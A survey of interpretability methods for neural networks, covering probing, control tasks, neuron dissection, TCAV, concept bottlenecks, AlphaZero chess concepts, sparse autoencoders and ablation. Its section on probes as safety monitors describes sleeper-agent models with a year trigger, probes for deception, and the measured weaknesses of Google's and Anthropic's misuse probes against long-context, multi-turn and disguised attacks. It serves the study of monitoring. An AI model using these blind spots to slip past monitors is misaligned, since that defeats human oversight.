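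A graph of this kind contains much more information than a saliency map. It could include a feature for a negated insult between "not bad" and a positive verdict, which a single score per word leaves out. But the graph describes the replacement model, which can reach the same output as the original by a different route. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did, which in some tasks is most of what needs explaining. The names of the features are human guesses, and a feature of the replacement model may have no causal role in the original. Researchers can check part of this by suppressing a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Without that check, a plausible graph deserves about as much trust as an untested saliency map.

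## Reading information out of hidden states with probes

An attribution score measures how much a word influenced the output, but not what the network computed about that word. To translate "love", for example, a system has to distinguish the noun from the verb, and its hidden states might contain that distinction. Researchers can test for it with a probe. Language researchers accumulated many probing results between 2016 and 2019, then found that many of them were hard to interpret. Probes now have a practical use in Google's Gemini models, where Google runs them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

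### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose the property is part of speech, with 45 possible tags such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". Researchers freeze the network's weights, run it on sentences that people have tagged, and train the probe to predict each word's tag from its hidden state h at one layer. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where A has one row of weights per tag and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training.

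The network's weights are frozen while the probe is trained. Otherwise, training could put the information into the hidden states, and the probe would detect it even if the original network hadn't encoded it. The probe also receives only one word's hidden state, so anything it gets right about the word's role in the sentence has to come from context that the network has already mixed into that state.

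Some researchers prefer a non-linear probe, which has one or two hidden layers of its own and can detect properties that a weighted sum misses, although this extra power also causes problems.

### What probes found in language models

Belinkov and colleagues (2017) probed neural translation systems for morphology, the grammatical information in a word's form, such as tense or number. Their probes were networks with one hidden layer. Later researchers counted the work among several studies in which probes predicted grammatical properties with high accuracy. Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences without grammatical labels, so they must have picked up these distinctions while learning to translate.

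Two years later, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, examined where such information is found in BERT, a transformer Google had trained on 3.3 billion words of English. Older language software worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, then working out who did what to whom. The paper tested in two ways whether BERT's 24 layers followed a similar order.

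In the first, the probe received a weighted average of all layers, Σ sₗhₗ, and learned the weights sₗ together with its own parameters. The weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ l·sₗ, summarises where the useful information is. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers weighted by how much each new layer improved the score. If the score rose from 80 to 88 with layer 1 and to 90 with layer 2, this average would be (1×8 + 2×2)/10 = 1.2.

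Both measures gave the same order: parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The smaller 12-layer BERT showed the same general pattern. But the two measures differed on the layers involved. Most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow statistics. In the smaller model, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before the network had used any context. The order is therefore better supported than any claim that a task happens at a particular layer.

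The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They switched to "organisation", meaning the sports team, only after labelling it as the thing being smoked, so a later stage influenced an earlier one. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the weighted-average analysis on a Dutch model and a multilingual one. The weights rose and fell smoothly from layer to layer, which suggests that these networks add and remove information gradually rather than in distinct stages.

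### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for parse trees, which connect all the words in a sentence, unlike part-of-speech tags, which each belong to a single word. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who has no food. In the parse tree, "chef" is one step from "was", and "store" is four steps away.

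If you know the number of steps between every two words, you can rebuild the tree by connecting all the words that are one step apart. So Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map B that turns distances between hidden states into distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j

They trained B on sentences parsed by people, minimising the average gap between the two sides. To get a tree for a new sentence, they computed all the distances and connected the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance.

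The left side is a squared distance because ordinary distances in space cannot match those in every tree. Take a word with three neighbours in the tree. Each neighbour is one step from the word and two steps from the other neighbours. No three points in space can all be at distance 1 from a centre and at distance 2 from each other, because every pair would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the centre. But if the three steps are perpendicular, Pythagoras gives a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 for every pair, which matches the tree.

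Hewitt and Manning found such maps for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model with recurrent layers, but not for their baselines. According to Oliver's Notes, a website of study notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links between words from the smaller BERT and 82.5% from the larger one. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post about the work, also describes a test in which several plural nouns separated a singular subject from its verb. The probe still placed the subject close to the verb, although some of its trees attached "the" to a verb, an error no real parser would make.

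The baselines are an important part of this evidence. The probe failed to build sensible trees when it received ELMo's word vectors from before any context had been added. A linear map evidently can't learn to parse from isolated words, so the network must have contributed something. Many other probing studies used more powerful probes, which made it much less clear whether the results came from the network or the probe.

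### Did the network or the probe learn the task?

A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples. If the hidden states only identify each word, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, and score well without using any grammatical information computed by the network. In the extreme case, if a hidden state preserves the whole sentence, some probe could learn any task that can be done from the sentence itself.

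Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. No network could have learned these tags from ordinary text. A probe can only predict them by recognising the word and looking up the memorised tag. They then defined

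selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and computed it for probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random tags for most words can do the same with real ones. The linear probe gives better evidence, but even it got 71.2% of the random tags right. Shrinking the non-linear probe's hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the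 most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help.

Linear probes aren't always the best choice, though. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, a linear-style probe scored 89.0% and a non-linear one 92.3%. The non-linear probe also scored 93.0% on the control version of the task, so its selectivity was slightly negative. But after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate was still non-linear. ELMo probably encodes some information about sentence structure in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

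Control tasks can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network running on the same word vectors. By accuracy alone, the second layer looks barely better than random weights. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word, which is easier there. This is plausible, and it means that a small difference in accuracy between layers is very weak evidence of which one represents grammar better.

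The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objected that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while its random tag never changes. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so it doesn't resemble a language task and may be a poor standard for judging probes on one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of adding a classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test, based on networks with random weights, had ranked it as the most selective. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random tags must be due to the probe alone.

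A control is useful when it matches the shortcut that researchers are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

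### Scoring probes by description length

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), asked how easily a probe can learn a task rather than how well it eventually performs. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits. With a probe, sending a tag takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that tag. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99.

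Bob needs the probe too, so the message length has to account for the probe's complexity. One solution is to send the tags in blocks. Alice sends the first block uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode and decode the second block, then retrain on both blocks and continue. The total message is short if h makes the property obvious, because the probe then predicts well after the first few blocks. A probe that has to memorise the vocabulary word by word predicts badly for much longer, and every wrong guess adds bits to the message.

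Hewitt and Liang had already found that their part-of-speech probes became more selective when trained on fewer sentences. Description length turns this observation into a score. Voita and Titov applied it to the large non-linear probe whose low selectivity had caused concern, and argued that researchers who use the score don't need to tune the probe's size by hand. The score still depends on the family of probes and the amount of data, so it is better for comparing layers or models than for measuring an absolute amount of information.

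### Information that the network doesn't use

Better controls can show that a property is present in the hidden states, but the network may still not use it. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one active when a sentence is in the past tense and the other when it is negative in tone. If the next layer gives the first neuron a weight of zero, a linear probe will still detect tense perfectly, although tense has no effect on the output.

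In a real network, a probe can easily find information that the network doesn't use. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or it may be correlated with a property that the network does use, as word frequency is with part of speech. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it could be there in a form that this kind of probe misses. Tenney and colleagues stated both limits in their BERT paper.

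Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. For example, researchers can delete the direction that the probe found (amnesic probing) or patch the activation along it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many criticisms of older probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to the mechanistic school's newer ones.

### Probes as safety monitors

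For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the information a probe finds. A probe that reliably detects dangerous requests, for example, is useful even if the direction it found plays no part in the model's answer, and users can judge it by its error rates.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried this on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the probe needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It used pairs of short exchanges in which the model was asked if it was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The average activation for "yes" minus the average for "no" gave a direction u. The score for a new prompt with activation h was the dot product h·u, which had an AUROC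 above 0.99.

The result is remarkable for such a crude method, but the explanation makes it less reassuring. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that triggered and normal prompts formed two clusters so far apart that many directions would separate them. The researchers had planted this behaviour themselves and given it a clear-cut trigger, so a tendency that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not stand out as much.

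Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes to strategic deception, and Google DeepMind researchers cite the work as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent. Deception is harder to label than part of speech because someone has to establish that the model was deceiving and not mistaken. If a probe is trained on staged lies, it could learn to detect signs of the staging instead of deception.

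#### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Misuse is easier to label, and companies have a strong economic reason to use probes for it. Checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost of running the first. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. The simplest was a linear probe whose score is averaged over all tokens. Another, an attention probe, learns which tokens to weight most. The one they selected for further experiments computes such weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. The table compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier (all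 figures are error rates in per cent):

| | Linear, averaged | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41 | 10.07 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
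| Very long prompts | 99.13 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Built up over several turns | 63.32 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Disguised as stories by Gemini | 47.56 | 43.39 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The linear probe missed almost every attack inside a very long prompt because it averages over all tokens. The harmless long prompts were over 900,000 tokens long on average. In a prompt of that length, an attack of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.06% of the tokens, so it barely changes the score. Taking the maximum over all tokens instead catches these attacks but causes false alarms, because among a million harmless tokens at least one will probably look suspicious. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the ordinary long prompts. The selected probe is a compromise between the two. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe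 directly on long prompts, which worked well but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

The selected probe's overall error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error figure can mislead because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can have an error of 2.64% and still miss 42% of the disguised attacks. The weighting is sensible, because if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 70 false alarms for every real attack.

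Companies therefore combine probes with slower classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts for which the probe's output was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. They report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. They also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

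#### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a linear probe at Anthropic to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe monitors both the prompt and the model's answer. It uses activations from all layers at once and smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when both were set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

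In the complete system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange for refusal. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

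These results are better than Google's, but the two can't be compared directly. The topics differ, and Kramár and colleagues point out that attack requests in cybersecurity look much like legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's testers attacked the combined system, so the results don't show how well the probe would work alone. Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that the probe has benefits beyond using little compute. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second external classifier's scores did, and combining the probe with Haiku stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers.

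A monitor also has to keep working when the model changes. A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one network, but companies continue to update their models after deployment. After an update, the probe's direction may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests, and the failure would not be visible from the probe alone. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested this problem with four safety monitors and twelve update conditions on two models, keeping each probe fixed while the model changed. It also examined whether developers can predict the damage in advance and repair old probes with little effort. Until they can, it is safest to remeasure a probe's error rates after every update.

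## Finding human concepts in neurons and directions

A probe can combine thousands of neurons to find a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled. Researchers have also tried to work out what single neurons respond to and to measure how much a network's output depends on a concept such as "striped". Most of this work began with image classifiers, but some of the best evidence comes from chess-playing networks.

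### Matching neurons to labelled images

People used to name neurons by looking at the images that activated them most, which is slow and subjective. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels marked the exact pixels that showed the concept.

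A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations rather than a single number. For each unit k, the method works as follows:

1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image x and mark the region Mₖ(x) where the unit is above its threshold.
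3. Compare this region with L꜀(x), the region labelled with concept c, and add up the results over the images:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. The cut-off is lenient, since two regions with the same total area need to share only about 8% of that area to pass. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better at comparing networks than at proving that a particular unit detects lamps.

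They checked the names on AlexNet, using a version trained to recognise places. Raters looked at 15 highlighted image patches for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The percentages below cover only the units for which raters accepted an earlier description written by a person:

| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions accepted by a second group | Automatic names accepted |
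|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names worked best in the last of these layers, where many units respond to objects and their parts. They did worst in the first layer, partly because the method can only return words from its own collection, which had few good ones for simple patterns. In layer 4, it gave the name "chequered" to a unit that a person had called a window detector.

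The most important experiment tested whether single neurons match human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. Earlier researchers had claimed that such mixtures look just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer. A rotation mixes activations without losing information, for example by replacing a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the next layer can undo it. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned individual neurons with human concepts to some extent, even though the network could have classified images equally well without this alignment.

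Other comparisons support this. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Networks trained to recognise scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, presumably because noticing a bed helps identify a bedroom. Tripling the width of the fifth layer also increased the number of concepts detected, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

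The method doesn't fully describe polysemantic neurons, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. It keeps only one name per unit and ignores all but the strongest 0.5% of activations, although weaker activations also affect the next layer. It also doesn't test whether the network uses a given unit for its task, for example whether it uses a lamp detector to recognise living rooms.

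### Neurons in language models

In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the neuron's value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding sentiment. This test gives better evidence than naming a neuron from a few examples, because it shows that the neuron affects the output.

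Searching for such neurons by eye would take too long in a large network. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) trained a linear probe for a property and used the size of its weights to rank neurons by how strongly they were associated with the property. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe can rely on one and ignore the other, so a neuron with a small weight may still be relevant. Like other probing results, these rankings also need a causal check. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early neuron studies in language processing included one, although few of the methods were causal by design.

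Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily people can misname a neuron. They found that the sentences in one dataset that activated a BERT neuron most strongly often had an obvious theme, but the top sentences in another dataset seemed to have a different one. For example, if a neuron responded to both dates and insults, its top sentences from an encyclopedia would be full of dates, while those from angry film reviews would be full of insults. Either set alone would suggest a simple but wrong name. Researchers can reduce this risk by examining several datasets and including sentences that activate the neuron only moderately.

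### Testing a classifier with a chosen concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from the concept instead of the neuron. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept that the user defines with examples. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a researcher does the following:

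1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction v perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped".
3. For each zebra photograph x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x))·v, where f(x) is the activation at that layer and h is the zebra score as a function of it. S(x) is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the score.
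4. Report the share of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0.

If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Step 2 is an ordinary linear probe. Unlike a probe, the derivative measures how the rest of the network responds to the direction.

Any two sets of pictures will produce a direction, even if it is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras at one layer. The test is fairly easy to pass, because with 500 repetitions even a small average difference from 0.5 can be significant. The score also depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a trivial amount in every photograph gets a perfect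 1.0.

Most of the results for two widely used image classifiers were expected, such as red being relevant to fire engines and stripes to zebras. But the "female" concept was also highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category to "ping-pong ball", although the networks had not learned to predict gender or race as classes.

To check the method against a nearly known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words printed on them. The printed word always matched the object in one training set and was often wrong in others. They measured each network's accuracy with the words removed to see how much it depended on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers followed these results closely. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the word mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the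 same as guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The scores showed that the model gave weight to a kind of aneurysm typical of grade 2 when it predicted grade 1. A doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less importance. Her advice is plausible, but they did not retrain the model to find out whether it would help.

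The example pictures can include more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The direction for "CEO" evidently included business clothing, so a high score for it wouldn't show that a classifier represented executives.

### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV looks for concepts in an already trained network. Koh and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks that have to make predictions through named concepts, which they called concept bottleneck models. In a model that identifies birds, the first part predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape from a photograph, and the second part predicts the species from these attributes alone. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

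This design requires people to label the concepts in the training data, and it can reduce accuracy if their list of concepts leaves out something useful. Koh and colleagues' models were somewhat less accurate than a standard network at identifying birds, but about equally good at grading arthritis from knee X-rays, probably because doctors already had a good list of concepts for knees.

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) drew attention to a more serious problem, called leakage. The first part usually outputs a probability for each concept, and the exact value can carry extra information. Suppose it gives "red wings" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A person reads both as "yes", but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. The prediction then depends on something that the named concepts don't describe, which the bottleneck is meant to prevent.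 Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information, but it also discards real uncertainty and can reduce accuracy further.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people wrote, so finding human concepts inside them isn't very surprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a harder test because it learned only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network that evaluates positions and proposes moves with a search that explores possible continuations.

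McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict chess concepts from the network's activations. They used positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them automatically, since a short program can compute concepts such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The concepts were 116 of their own and the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They repeated the probing at every layer and at many stages of training, which showed where in the network and when in training the probes could predict each concept.

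Many concepts were hard to predict from the raw board or from the untrained network, so the probes' accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned. Accuracy began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the network's 20 layers, it typically levelled off around the tenth. In the 12 cases where one probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function describes the current board, while AlphaZero's network apparently already accounted for the capture.

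Probes for some human concepts became less accurate as AlphaZero improved. For Stockfish's measure of threats, accuracy rose at first and then fell. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. They also had to start from concepts that people already knew how to compute.

#### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have. They selected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse alternatives. If zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of a worse one, they looked for a direction v that

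minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small makes v depend on few neurons. In practice the conditions need some margin, because v = 0 would otherwise satisfy all of them. The resulting direction represents something more present throughout the good plan than the bad one. For scenarios in which the good plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

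Most of the directions were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could reconstruct those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games, or better. This is only a rough test of novelty, since players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

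Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
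|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this is hard to reconcile with those counts, which imply at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that larger figure, although 13 concepts tested on four people are a small sample.

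In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would advance a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

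This is probably the strongest evidence for concept-based interpretability on a real task. Experts had to use what they learned on new problems, whereas most studies in this line only test whether a concept's name fits its examples. But the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the improvement may partly come from a general lesson, such as to consider stranger moves. The student networks did have such a comparison, so the evidence that specific concepts can be taught is better for them than for people. Schut and colleagues also struggled to put the concepts into words, and it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

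### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find directions in a network's activations without a list of concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding that began in the 1990s, notably by Olshausen and Field in 1996. Sparse coding describes a signal x, such as a small patch of a photograph, as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary D. In its standard form, it chooses D and the coefficients a to minimise

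‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most coefficients to zero. The dictionary can contain more elements than x has entries.

A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a hidden state h instead of a photograph. It computes the coefficients directly with a single layer, for example f = max(0, Wh + b), instead of searching for the best ones for each input as sparse coding does. This makes it fast enough for the many activations that a language model produces.

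The larger dictionary is meant to handle polysemantic neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual explanation for these neurons, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. If so, no rotation of the layer could give every feature its own neuron, but a dictionary with many more directions than neurons might separate them. The penalty here limits each input to a few features, each of which can involve every neuron in the layer, whereas the penalty in the AlphaZero study limited each concept to a few neurons.

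Sparse autoencoders, like TCAV, rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Researchers name the autoencoders' features much as they name neurons, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning about BERT applies to these features too.

The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that researchers can find concepts they hadn't thought of, and can look for thousands at once. But there is no correct answer to check a feature against, whereas a direction trained on pictures of stripes can be tested on other pictures of stripes. Barez and colleagues list duplicated features, and features that change with the random starting point of training, among the method's known failures. When people can already label a concept, it makes sense to check whether an ordinary linear probe works better.

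## Changing internal parts to test their causal role

Once researchers have linked a neuron or a direction to a concept, they can change its value while the network runs and see whether the output changes. Language researchers were doing this in translation systems by 2018, three years before Olah and his colleagues turned to language models. The language researchers switched off neurons and attention heads, erased grammatical information, and copied activations from one sentence to another. The mechanistic school later used the same kinds of intervention to trace whole circuits.

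### Switching off neurons and heads

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the most important neurons in recurrent networks that translate from English into five other languages. They assumed that separately trained networks learn many of the same useful properties, so an important neuron in one network should have a close match in another. This let them rank the 500 neurons in one layer by how strongly they correlated with neurons in other networks, without deciding in advance what the neurons should represent. They then set some of the neurons to zero during translation. In an English–Spanish system, zeroing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

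A drop in translation quality after a neuron is deleted shows that the neuron matters but not what it does. One highly informative neuron in an English–Arabic system had mostly positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative ones on past-tense verbs, including irregular verbs such as "held". It also responded weakly to some nouns ending in "s". Anthony Bau and colleagues could alter the tense, number or gender of a translation, with varying success, by changing the activations of single neurons. This gives better evidence of a neuron's role than deletion does, because the output has to change in a particular way.

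Attention heads are larger units, and some of them have fairly clear roles. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation transformers with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Some heads nearly always attended to the next or previous word, and others tracked grammatical relations. In a system trained on subtitles, one head attended most strongly from a verb to its subject 77% of the time. Always choosing the most common relative position would have found the subject 45% of the time.

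To find out how many heads the system needed, they multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, where 1 keeps the head and 0 removes it. They then continued training with the loss

translation loss + λ · Σ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger λ removes more of them. Ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full system on the harder of two English–Russian datasets, and four were enough to stay within 0.25 on subtitles. Heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last.

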